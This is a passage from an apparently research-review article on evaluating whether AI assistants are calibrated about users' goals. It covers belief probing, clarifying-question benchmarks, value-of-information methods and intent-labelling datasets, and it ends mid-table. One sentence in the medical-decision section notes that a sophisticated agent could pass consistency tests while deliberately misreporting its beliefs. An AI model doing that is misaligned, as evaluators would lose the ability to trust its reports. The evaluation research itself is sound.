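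The researchers then changed the belief directly. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the user clearly had a certain preference, such as for short flights, and blended this average into the model's activations in a new conversation. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change when the new preference would change the Bayesian assistant's recommendation and otherwise stay the same. The score averages the success rates on these two kinds of cases, so a model that never changes its answer scores 0.50. The model trained by Bayesian teaching scored 0.77, while the oracle-trained model barely exceeded 0.50. Transferring the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs to the oracle-trained model raised the latter's score to 0.61, which suggests that the oracle-trained model lacked both a good belief and a reliable way of acting on one.

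When the belief decoded from each model's activations was put into the exact decision rule, agreement with the Bayesian assistant rose by 2 percentage points to 86% for the model trained with Bayesian teaching, and by 9 points to 78% for the oracle-trained model. The oracle-trained model's activations held information about the user that its recommendations didn't fully reflect.

The effect of changing the belief was smaller in Llama and near chance in Qwen. Training also hardly improved Qwen's elicited beliefs, so two different methods failed to find a belief that explained the model's recommendations.

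### Sharper than the reference, but not necessarily overconfident

The trained models gave their chosen flight an average probability of 0.74 with Bayesian teaching and 0.72 with oracle training, while the Bayesian assistant gave its own choice 0.46 at β = 1. The Bayesian assistant's choice matched the user's 81% of the time, so 0.46 is far too low as a forecast of what the user would pick. The gap between the two is therefore not strong evidence that the trained models are overconfident.

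The softmax converts scores into choice probabilities, which differ from the probabilities that the user wants each flight. Suppose the assistant knows for certain that a user cares only about price, with a weight of −1. Three flights cost $190, $550 and $820, which are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 on the task's price scale, so their scores are −0.1, −0.5 and −0.8. The softmax gives the cheapest flight a probability of 0.46 at β = 1 and 0.79 at β = 4. Yet the user will pick that flight every time, and the assistant's belief about the user has zero entropy in both cases.

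A fair test compares a model's confidence with how often the user wanted the flight it chose. The agreement rates don't show how often that was. If the assistant is right 81% of the time and a model agrees with it 84% of the time, the model could be right anywhere from 65% to 97% of the time. Qiu and colleagues' accuracy figures for the same models allow a rough comparison.

| Gemma model | Average probability of its choice | Matches the Bayesian assistant | Matches the user |
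|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian teaching | 0.74 | 84% | 76% |
| Oracle training | 0.72 | 69% | 61% |

On these figures, the oracle-trained model is overconfident by about 11 percentage points, while the model trained with Bayesian teaching is close to calibrated. The numbers in the last column come from different sets of flights and follow five observed choices instead of four, so a difference of two points means little. The comparison still shows why distance from the reference can mislead, since the two models are almost equally sharp but the one with Bayesian teaching is right much more often.

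The model learned to predict the Bayesian assistant's recommendation, and it matches that recommendation 84% of the time. Its confidence of 0.74 is therefore 10 points too low for predicting the recommendation, though it is roughly right for predicting the user's choice.

The decoded beliefs are more direct evidence that the models are too confident, but only with inconsistent users. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one or three of each user's choices with random ones, the decoded beliefs of both models had lower entropy than the Bayesian assistant's. The Bayesian-teaching model's beliefs diverged from the assistant's by 0.52 with one random choice and 0.58 with three. Raising the decoded probabilities to the power of about 0.2, a temperature of 5, reduced these figures to 0.083 and 0.059, so nearly all of the difference was in how concentrated the beliefs were.

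The researchers suspect the probes are responsible. They trained the probes on consistent users, for whom the correct belief is usually sharp, so the probes may produce sharp beliefs whatever the model represents. Retraining them on conversations with random choices would help show whether the sharpness comes from the probes or from the model.

### When the reference is wrong

The reference posterior is calibrated only if its assumptions about users are correct. A wrong prior can make an accurate assistant look overconfident. In an invented example, 90% of travellers prefer cheap flights and 10% prefer expensive ones. One traveller makes a choice that is twice as likely from someone who prefers expensive flights as from someone who prefers cheap ones. The table compares the correct belief about this traveller with a reference that assumes both preferences are equally common.

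| | Prefers cheap | Prefers expensive | Entropy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.474 | 0 |
| Reference with an even prior | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.637 | 0.336 |

A language model with the correct belief would have lower entropy than the reference and a KL divergence of 0.567 from it. The model would appear wrong on both measures, even though the error is in the reference, which overestimates the probability that the traveller prefers expensive flights.

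Qiu and colleagues also replaced the simulated users with 500 people, who rated their own preferences and then chose flights in five rounds. Most preferred cheap flights, so the assumption that all preferences are equally common was wrong. Untuned Gemma scored 37% with the original simulated users but about 60% with simulated users who had the participants' stated preferences. Its expectations about people, which had hurt its performance in the artificial population, helped in this more realistic one, although it still failed to improve over the rounds.

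The Bayesian assistant also wrongly assumes that people always choose according to their preferences. Participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time on average, and about 60% of participants departed from them at least twice in five rounds. Under the assistant's rule, a single inconsistent choice reduces the probability of the person's stated preferences to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If those preferences are the true ones, the assistant assigns them infinite surprisal. But people may also describe their preferences badly, in which case their choices may be the better guide.

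Models trained with Bayesian teaching recommended flights to people more accurately than the Bayesian assistant did. In a separate simulation, Gemma trained this way was also more accurate than the Bayesian assistant when users chose wrongly 10% to 60% of the time. The models' departures from exact inference made them more tolerant of users' mistakes. An evaluator who measured only how far the models diverged from the Bayesian assistant would have counted this tolerance as an error.

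A reference posterior is best for testing whether a model reasons correctly under shared assumptions. Testing whether the model is calibrated about users also requires a record of what those users wanted. If the two tests disagree, the evaluator should compare the reference's surprisal with its entropy before attributing the disagreement to the model.

### Ranking preferences well and estimating them badly

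In the flight task, each user has one set of preferences and always follows it. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) simulates users whose choices vary from one request to the next. A user might ask an assistant to order a cappuccino without saying which of six coffee-ordering tools to use. The simulator gives each user a probability for each tool and, for each request, draws the tool the user wants from that distribution. Because the true distribution is known, an evaluator can calculate its entropy and the KL divergence directly.

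The simulation covers 60 tools in ten domains, with 50 users making 500 requests each. After each request, the assistant learns only whether it picked the right tool. One method tested records each tool's success rate and, after trying the tools, always uses the most successful one. Another, called a bandit, also adds a bonus to the scores of tools it has tried less often, so it continues to explore.

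Gan and colleagues compared the estimated and true distributions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two put the tools in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In the tests with varied preferences, the success-rate table averaged 0.40 and the bandit 0.54. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a method can score well on it and still have a very large KL divergence.

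The success-rate table shows how this can happen. Suppose a user wants six tools 60%, 15%, 10%, 7%, 5% and 3% of the time. The assistant tries each once, and only the favourite succeeds. If the favourite succeeds, there is a 66% chance that the other five all fail. Their success rates are then zero, and the favourite's can never fall that low, so the assistant never tries them again. The method divides each success rate by the total to get probabilities, so the favourite receives 1 and the other tools receive 0.

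With the usual treatment of ties, this estimate has a rank correlation of 0.65, which is above the average for either method. But it gives five tools zero probability, and the user wants one of them 40% of the time, so the KL divergence is infinite. If the evaluator gives each of the five a minimum probability, the KL divergence is 1.50 with a minimum of one in a thousand, 4.26 with one in a million and 7.03 with one in a billion. The ranking is the same in all three cases.

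The same ranking can also occur with underconfidence. When Gan and colleagues need probabilities from the bandit's scores, they apply a softmax with β = 3. If the scores equalled the six true percentages, with no exploration bonus, the softmax would give the favourite only 0.49 instead of 0.60. The belief would be underconfident even though the rank correlation would be a perfect 1 and the KL divergence just 0.057.

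Better choices don't guarantee better estimates either. In 10% of requests, the user names a tool other than their favourite. Adding a language model to detect these requests raised the success-rate method's accuracy on new requests from 33% to 42%. But its rank correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.29, possibly because the table counts each success with a named tool as evidence of the user's habits, even though the user asked for that tool as an exception.

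### Whether stated probabilities explain decisions

A model's stated probability can be well calibrated and still have little relation to how the model acts. The medical experiments by Yamin and colleagues, described earlier, test for this in two ways that don't require knowing how the model weighs different outcomes.

The earlier finding that models' decisions contain information missing from their stated probabilities came from a test that can also be applied to goals. Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests to clean up a folder and each time states a 0.90 probability that the user wants the files sorted. In 80 cases it sorts them immediately, and 70 of those users wanted sorting. In the other 20 it asks a question, and only 5 of those users wanted sorting. Although its stated probability never changed, the assistant acted as if it could tell the clear requests from the doubtful ones.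 Using its actions as well as its stated probability would reduce the squared error in predicting the user's goal by a third, from 0.1875 to 0.125.

Yamin and colleagues tested four model configurations on four medical datasets, with 200 cases in each. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The decisions contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Including the decision reduced squared error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The reductions varied widely between datasets, and a few combinations showed no improvement.

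Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the extra information in the model's decisions. Any correction based only on the stated number treats two cases with the same number identically, even if the model's decisions distinguish between them. An evaluator can therefore correct an assistant's overconfidence on average without recovering the belief that explains what it does.

The other test is whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. An assistant that reports a higher probability of sorting should more often choose actions that suit sorting, even if it is never certain to choose them. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six were compatible with a weaker version in which decisions sometimes stay the same, and one clearly failed.

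Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. The probability that a patient has a condition should equal the average of its probabilities given each possible value of another fact, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually violated this rule by more than a statistical model trained on the same data did. Models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one, so a stated probability can help predict what a model will do even if it isn't part of a coherent set of beliefs.

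A model that passed both tests of decisions might still not hold the belief it reports. Passing means only that some reasonable agent with that belief could have made similar decisions on those cases. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

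## Tasks with part of the instruction removed

Researchers can also obtain a known goal by removing part of a complete instruction. In an example from Dong and colleagues, "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" becomes "buy a t-shirt". The researchers keep the full instruction as the user's true intent, and a simulated user reveals the missing details if the assistant asks.

This design would make the overconfidence gap easy to estimate, because the evaluator knows the deleted details and could ask the assistant for its probabilities over colours, brands and sizes before it acts. Studies that use the design have mostly measured whether the assistant asks for the missing details and whether it completes the task.

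### Whether the missing detail matters

An assistant may not need the detail removed from an instruction. It can sometimes find a missing file name by listing the folder, or the detail may make no difference to the result. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, therefore had AI agents attempt each shortened instruction several times. They took the original tasks from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (tool use), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repair).

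A language model first splits each instruction into segments and rates how critical and how guessable each one is. It can then delete a segment, replace it with a vague reference such as "the file", or substitute a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". In the published tasks, it deletes one or two segments. Each shortened instruction is then classified based on the agents' attempts at the task.

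| Class | What happens without the detail |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt fails |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeed, and results vary |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeds |
| New task | Every attempt fails the original test in the same way, because the agents complete a different but valid task |

Removing part of an instruction can leave a new task that is complete without the missing detail. For example, deleting the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request for all users. Pu and colleagues discard such cases. Of 233 shortened instructions from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. The researchers chose the mix of classes in the final set of 285, so that mix doesn't show how often missing details matter in practice.

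The classes also depend on which agents make the attempts and how many they make. If an agent can complete a shortened task 20% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three attempts will all fail, which would make the missing detail look essential.

The table shows how often four models completed an MCP-Atlas task at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Full instruction | Shortened | Shortened, with a user to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
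|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Two models scored 100% on the full instructions because the researchers kept only tasks that these models had completed. Deleting details lowered scores, and asking about them recovered much but not all of the loss.

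How often a model asked questions depended on the kind of task. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. It completed 79% of the shortened SWE-Bench Pro tasks whether or not it had a user to ask. Answers may still have been useful on these tasks, since GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask a user.

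### Ambiguity in the middle of a search

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) blur details instead of deleting whole segments. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent must answer through several steps of web search. The questions contain 463 ambiguous points. Of these points, 176 fit several things, 109 fit several versions or dates, 53 leave the standard of comparison open, and 125 contain a factual error.

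One original question concerns a game by Pathea Games that won the bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards. In the blurred version, the game only "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent picks the wrong game, later searches still return plausible results, so the agent gets no sign of its mistake. If the agent asks about the missing detail, the simulated user names the prize.

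Tao and colleagues tested models with and without a hint that requests might be ambiguous. The table gives averages for the ten models with valid results in both conditions.

| Measure | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 28.6% | 33.7% |
| Search steps passed | 50.1% | 57.6% |
| Ambiguity detection (F1) | 45.3% | 64.9% |

The F1 score combines the share of ambiguous points that led the agent to ask the right question with the share of its questions that were warranted. The hint improved this score far more than it improved the answers. With the hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.8% to 53.1% correct, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 39.8% to 38.9% even though it asked nearly twice as many questions. Ambiguity was a large part of the difficulty, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81.0% of questions correctly when they were unambiguous.

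An agent is credited with detection only if it asks a question, so an agent that notices two candidates and silently picks one gets the same score as an agent that never notices the second. Without the hint, Qwen3.6-Max averaged only 0.07 questions per task, but about 95% of its questions were on target, so its low detection score doesn't mean it was unable to ask good questions.

The researchers also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models all reached. Agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed after at most three searches passed 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more than three passed 51.9%. Tao and colleagues interpret the repeated searches as a sign that the agents already knew of several candidates. If so, the agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed had doubts and failed to act on them, which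 is different from being overconfident. But harder points may take more searches and produce more wrong guesses. The agents gave no probabilities, so the results don't show whether an agent that guessed was 57% sure or 99% sure.

### Confidence in the request and in the action

Matsnev did collect confidence scores. At each step, the agent first rates its uncertainty about the request on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero means the request specifies everything, 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then proposes an action and states its confidence that the action will help complete the task. If its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or higher, it must ask for clarification instead of acting.

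Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two benchmarks. WebShop tasks, set in a simulated online shop, lost words such as "black" and "leather". ALFWorld tasks, set in a simulated household, lost either the object or the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". Matsnev tested five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B) with this method and two others that produce a single confidence score, using 100 tasks for each combination. The table shows average F1 scores for asking when a task was incomplete, and the score an agent would get by asking every time.

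| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Single score, with past scores kept in view | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate scores for request and action | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Always asking (calculated) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the scores raised F1 considerably, but F1 favors agents that ask a lot. With separate scores, accuracy in choosing whether to ask was 68% on household tasks and 49% on shopping tasks, while always asking would be right in 50%.

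In Matsnev's calibration results, the reliability diagrams compare the agent's confidence in its final action with whether it completed the whole task. The agent rates its uncertainty about the request on a scale but never assigns probabilities to possible goals, so neither the diagrams nor the scores show whether it was overconfident about what the user wanted.

For GPT-5.1, the curves lie below the diagonal for every method and benchmark, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. The other four models were overconfident too. On the unmodified shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 with separate scores succeeded 26% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.447. Because the whole curve is below the diagonal, its average confidence must have been about 0.71. These tasks had nothing removed, so missing details can't be the only cause of the overconfidence. Part of the gap may also come from comparing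 confidence in an action with success on the whole task, since an action can be a useful step in a task that later fails.

The same confidence scores still ranked runs well. If we pick one successful and one failed run from these shopping tasks, the successful run has the higher final confidence about 90% of the time. Like rank correlation, this measure depends only on the order of the scores, so the result can be good even when every score is far too high. The agent also gives its final score after seeing how most of the run went, which makes ranking easier.

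However, a ranking can be good for reasons unrelated to confidence. Matsnev also multiplied the scores from all steps together. On the household tasks, 1 divided by the number of steps separated successes from failures even better than this product did, because failed runs were longer.

### What a clarifying question is worth

Neither of Matsnev's scores takes account of how much a question would help or how much it would bother the user. Dong and colleagues calculate both in a method based on the value of information:

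1. The model states a probability for each possible value of the hidden factor, such as each disease a patient might have.
2. It proposes questions with a fixed set of answers and predicts how likely each answer is.
3. For each possible answer, it states what its new belief would be.
4. It calculates how much better it expects to do after each question than by acting now. It asks the best question if the gain exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts.

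If U(g, a) is the value of action a to a user with goal g, the expected value of acting on a belief b is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(g) U(g, a)

and the value of a question is

Σ P(answer) V(belief after that answer) − V(b)

In the downloads example, the right task still has a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, and we assume that asking the user any question subtracts 0.15. The assistant can ask "Do you want the files sorted?" or show a menu of all four goals. If the user answers "no", the most likely remaining goal has a probability of 0.50 under either distribution.

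| | Assistant's belief | True shares |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sorting immediately | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Value after the yes-or-no question | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95 | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80 |
| Value after the menu | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from the yes-or-no question | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gain from the menu | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gain from the menu minus its cost | −0.05 | 0.25 |

As before, the overconfident assistant sorts the files without asking. Its users get an average value of 0.60, whereas the menu would have given them 0.85. The same thing happens at any cost between 0.10 and 0.40.

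The wrong belief also makes the user's answers less useful. If the assistant asked the yes-or-no question and the user said "no", it would delete duplicates, which only 20% of users who say "no" want. Asking would raise the average value from 0.60 to 0.68, a gain smaller than the penalty for asking. With an accurate belief, the assistant would respond to a "no" by moving the files to another drive, and the average value would be 0.80.

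Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping requests with details removed. It matched or beat the best of the tuned alternatives, such as asking until confidence reaches a threshold, in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that combined animal guessing with medical diagnosis, the method with Gemini beat every alternative when the penalty per question was 0.05 or less. At 0.10 it did worse than the best alternative, and at 0.20 it did worse than an assistant that never asks.

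Overconfidence can also make a model ask too many questions, if it expects an answer to leave it surer than it should be. Suppose an assistant knows the true shares for the downloads message but wrongly expects to be 90% sure of the user's goal after a "no". It would value the yes-or-no question at 0.36 instead of 0.20. The published results don't show whether this explains Gemini's losses.

Dong and colleagues checked calibration by comparing the probability the model gave its top guess with how often that guess was right. The check covered animals, diseases and flights, but not shopping requests, the only one of the four tasks with deleted details. The models were reasonably calibrated for animals and less so for diseases. The researchers used the top guess because they had no true distribution to compare with, but measuring the overconfidence gap doesn't require one.

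### What a failure to ask reveals

An assistant that follows this rule shows the menu when

(1 − confidence) × (loss from doing the wrong task) > cost of asking

If the assistant doesn't ask, we learn only that its confidence was at least 1 − cost / loss, where cost and loss are the values it assumed. In the downloads example, the loss is 1. If a wrong task were worth −1 instead of 0, the loss would be 2, and the same overconfident assistant would show the menu because it would expect doing so to gain 0.20 at a cost of 0.15. An assistant may also not follow this rule at all, and may seldom ask because its training rewarded finishing tasks without interruption.

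There is good evidence that whether a model asks a question depends on more than its belief about what the user wants. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same 100 shortened MCP-Atlas tasks with different notes about the user. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when the note described a supervisor waiting to help and 124 when it described a busy executive. The missing information was the same, so a change in belief probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the supervisor note also included an instruction not to guess, and the executive note included one to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The notes therefore changed the model's instructions as well as how disruptive a question would seem.

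Dong and colleagues changed only the cost. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced GPT-4.1's average from 2.95 questions per shopping request to 1.74. Matsnev required the agent to ask at an uncertainty of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the share of household tasks with incomplete instructions on which GPT-5.1 asked fell from 48% to 4%.

DiscoBench's hint is harder to interpret because it may overcome a habit of not asking, make asking seem more welcome, or give the agent a reason to doubt its reading of the request.

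To distinguish between the explanations, an experimenter could state the value of doing the right task and the wrong task, offer the menu at a range of costs, and tell the assistant the true share of users with each goal in half the runs. The table gives the predictions for the downloads message.

| Reason for not asking | Costs at which it shows the menu | Effect of telling it the true shares |
|---|---|---|
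| Overconfidence | Below 0.10 | Shows the menu at costs up to 0.40 |
| High assumed cost | Up to 0.40, once it accepts the stated cost | None |
| Trained habit | Seldom at any cost | Little or none |

An assistant might add a hidden cost to the stated cost of asking. With an accurate belief and a hidden cost of 0.30, it would stop asking at a stated cost of 0.10, just like the overconfident assistant. Doubling the loss from a wrong task would distinguish the two even without revealing the shares, because the overconfident assistant would then stop asking at 0.20 and the other at 0.50. The experimenter should also record how often the favoured goal is right, to confirm that the assistant's confidence is too high.

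### Whether the deleted detail is the right answer

People who leave out a detail may differ from those whose detail a researcher deletes. Suppose 80% of shoppers care about the colour of a shirt and 90% of those mention it, while shoppers who don't care never mention it. Only 29% of requests that mention no colour then come from someone who cares. In a benchmark that deletes colours from complete requests, every user had a colour in mind. An assistant that gives a probability of 0.71 to "any colour will do" would be calibrated for the real shoppers but would look badly overconfident in the benchmark.

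Matsnev's instructions have the agent consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference, which steers it towards the benchmark's assumption. That suits tasks with deleted details, but an assistant whose users don't mind which option it picks could end up asking needless questions.

Pu and colleagues' filter removes cases in which the agents all complete the same alternative task. It can keep requests that have several reasonable readings, even though only one counts as correct. An evaluator could reduce this problem by grouping original instructions that become identical when shortened. If a dozen requests all become "buy a t-shirt", the colours named in the originals give a distribution to compare with the assistant's belief. That distribution would still come from the benchmark and may not match what real shoppers want.

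Simulated users are also easier to question than people. Matsnev's agent receives the whole original instruction as soon as it requests clarification, without having to write a question. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers only questions about the deleted segments and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement. In DiscoBench, one question refers to a country as the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname the researchers invented. When asked, the simulated user corrects this to the "Land of Windmills", but a person who had misremembered the nickname might not be able to. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may not reproduce the noise and unpredictability of real replies.

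Unhelpful replies change when an assistant should ask. If only a third of users answered the downloads menu, whatever their goal, its value under the true shares would fall from 0.40 to 0.13, below the 0.15 penalty for showing it. Sorting immediately would then be the right decision, but a benchmark whose simulated users always answer would count it as a mistake.

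## Benchmarks with intent labelled by people

When researchers delete a detail from a request, they know what the original goal was. Most requests that people write for themselves come with no record of the goal, so researchers often ask other people to read them and label the intent. The label can be a single correct intent, a set of acceptable interpretations, or a count of how many annotators chose each interpretation.

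### What each kind of label can measure

| Label | For the downloads message | What an evaluator can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| One correct intent | Sort the files | Accuracy, surprisal and Brier score, and the average overconfidence gap over many requests |
| Set of acceptable interpretations | Any of the four goals | How much of the set the assistant found, how many of its interpretations are valid, and how much probability it put outside the set |
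| Distribution of judgments | 60, 8, 12 and 20 of 100 annotators | Cross-entropy, entropy, KL divergence and the gap for this one request |

One label per request is enough to test average calibration, because each label acts as one draw from the readings that annotators would give, but it isn't enough to measure how ambiguous a particular request is. Suppose every request in a benchmark has two readings, and an assistant always gives the first a probability of 0.60. In one version of the benchmark, annotators would split 60 to 40 between the first and second readings on every request. In another, they would all agree on each request, with the first reading right for 60% of requests and the second for the rest. The assistant's cross-entropy is 0.673 and its gap is zero in both versions. However, its belief is exactly right only in the first version. In the second, every request is clear,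 and the assistant has learned nothing from the wording.

A second annotator would distinguish the two versions, since the annotators would agree on 52% of requests in the first and on all of them in the second. In general, two independent annotators disagree with probability 1 − Σ p(g)², which is the unavoidable part of the Brier score. Two labels per request are therefore enough to estimate how much of an assistant's Brier score comes from wrong beliefs.

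KL divergence needs far more labels than the overconfidence gap does. With five annotators instead of the 100 in the table, the less common goals would often get no votes. The entropy of the votes would average 0.753 instead of 1.085, and a perfect belief would appear to have a KL divergence of 0.332. The overconfidence gap doesn't have this bias, because it uses the labels only to compute the average surprisal.

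These calculations assume that each label is one person's judgment. Many datasets instead publish a majority vote or the decision of a third annotator who settles disputes. Such labels make accurate beliefs look too cautious, as in the earlier example of majority voting.

### IntentGrasp

*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) combines 49 existing datasets into a multiple-choice test of intent. Just over half of the test items concern daily life, such as banking and travel. Others are about why a scientist cited a paper or what a hateful post was meant to achieve, so the benchmark covers much more than requests to assistants.

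The source datasets name intents with short labels such as "uses", which mean little out of context. The researchers rewrote about 2,000 of these by hand as full statements, following the original annotation guidelines. Each item offers up to ten options, including every correct intent. The wrong options are randomly chosen from the other intents in the same source. The benchmark has 12,909 test items, 72% of which have a single correct answer, and 262,759 training items.

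The hard subset, called the Gem Set, has 470 items. The researchers built it from items that every open-weight model had failed on its first run, and balanced it across subject areas. The table gives F1 scores for six of the 20 models. The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered random samples of the full set.

| | Full test set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 22% |
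| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 44% | 4% |
| Random guessing | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated human score | 81% | 83% |

Seventeen of the 20 models did worse than random guessing on the hard subset. For the 11 open-weight models, this follows largely from how the researchers picked the items. The other six are commercial models that the researchers didn't use to pick items, so their low scores suggest that they tend to choose the same wrong options as the open-weight models. Either the models make the same mistake or an answer that a reasonable reader would accept is labelled wrong, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

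The human score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no people took the test. Yin and colleagues estimated it from figures reported for the source datasets, mostly rates of agreement between annotators. They list figures for only 20 of the 49 datasets, and those 20 supply 40% of the test items. Averaging the figures, weighted by number of items, reproduces the 81%. Some of the figures are raw percentages, others are corrected for chance agreement, and one dataset counts as 100% because an expert labelled it. The estimate is higher for the hard subset than for the full set because Yin and colleagues applied each dataset's overall figure to items chosen for their difficulty, on which people probably agree less.

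Training on the benchmark raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 38% to 71% on the full set. When the researchers left one subject area out of the training at a time, the model still improved in each omitted area. They take this as evidence that the training teaches a general understanding of intent. The size of the improvement varied widely, though. On teaching dialogues, the score rose from 20% to 33% without training in that area and to 39% with it. On empathetic responses, it rose from 18% to only 19% without such training, but to 69% with it. In that area, the model seems to have lacked knowledge of the dataset's labelling scheme more than an understanding of people. A model that interprets a message sensibly but doesn't know the scheme could look badly overconfident.

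### When the request and the goal differ

Programmers call it an "XY problem" when someone asks about the solution they have in mind (X) without saying what they want to achieve (Y). For example, someone who wants to strip the extension from file names might ask how to remove the last four characters. A literal answer works for "photo.jpg" but not for "photo.jpeg". *XYEval* (2026) argues that an assistant that carries out X faithfully has still failed to communicate, because it received the words correctly but missed their purpose.

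*XYBench* (2026) collects such requests from three sources: Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange threads with an XY-problem tag, a hand-picked set of other real queries, and WikiHow guides into which the researchers inserted mistakes a user might make. For the forum threads, the researchers take the underlying goal from the posted answers, which is easier than inferring it from the question because people answering often state what the asker really wanted. They also look in the answers for a solution to the stated request, a solution to the underlying goal and an explanation of the misconception. They exclude threads in which the solution to the stated request seemed more helpful, leaving 1,557 threads from Stack Overflow and 184 from Stack Exchange.

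People who answer technical questions know the subject and can see where an approach will fail, so their interpretation of the asker's goal deserves some weight. But they are still inferring someone else's goal, and they may redirect a person who had a good reason for an unusual request, such as a rule at work that forbids the standard solution.

The selection also makes calibration harder to measure, because every retained forum thread has a goal that differs from the request. Suppose this is true of 5% of all technical questions, and an assistant that can't tell them apart gives each question a 0.05 probability of having a different goal behind it. That belief is calibrated for forum users in general. On the retained threads, however, its surprisal would be 3.00 and its entropy 0.20, so the assistant would look extremely overconfident that users' goals match their literal requests. An assistant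 that suspected a hidden goal behind every question would score perfectly. A test of calibration would have to include ordinary threads at their natural rate.

### Lists of interpretations

When several interpretations are acceptable, an assistant can present all of them. Saparina and Lapata trained a model with 4 billion parameters to list the interpretations and answer each one in a single response. In one example, a passage names several powers that ruled Silesia. A user who has just asked about Bohemia then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The user could mean the state before Bohemia, the state after it or the ruler in the 14th century.

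The training uses reinforcement learning and needs only the valid answers as labels, which can come from annotators who disagreed. The reward depends on how many valid answers a question has:

- If there are several, the reward is the share of them that the model found. With three valid answers, finding two earns 0.67.
- If there is only one, the reward is the share of the model's answers that are correct. The right answer plus two spurious ones earns 0.33.

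The reward therefore penalizes spurious interpretations only when the question is clear. On the Silesia question, a model that listed the three valid answers and two invented ones would still earn the full reward. The researchers report that their model covered more of the valid answers than the baseline methods did, and that human evaluators found its interpretations meaningful.

The reward also determines how probable a second interpretation must be before the model should add it. A single correct answer earns 1 if the question is clear and 0.5 if it is ambiguous, while listing both possible answers earns 0.5 if it is clear and 1 if it is ambiguous. Listing both therefore earns more on average when the probability of ambiguity exceeds 0.5. Only 11% of the conversational questions in the original training data were ambiguous, but Saparina and Lapata repeated these until they outnumbered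 the clear ones by three to one. When the passage gives no clue about whether a question is ambiguous, training thus rewards listing both readings, even though a single answer would usually be right on the original mix.

The finished list has no probabilities, so an evaluator can't calculate its entropy or surprisal. An assistant that lists all four goals for the downloads message might give sorting a probability of 0.90, 0.60 or 0.25. The evaluator could treat the listed goals as equally likely, but then every complete list would have a gap of zero, whatever the assistant believed.

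A list that leaves out moving the files still fails the 20% of users who want that. This is overconfidence in the numerical sense only if the assistant also states a probability that the user's goal is on the list. If it states 0.95, an evaluator could compare that with the 80% of users whose goal is listed. A complete list doesn't guarantee caution, because an assistant can name all four goals and then sort the files without asking.

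### Unsupported claims about a user

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may base its guess about a goal on what it believes about the person. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested whether such beliefs go beyond the evidence. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The assistant sees only three facts, for example that the user is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat that knocked over some coffee. It then does six tasks, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home.

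Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted every claim about the user from the responses and put each into one of four categories. The shares are averages over the 12 models tested.

| Category | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: restates a fact | A user who went climbing enjoys climbing | 26% |
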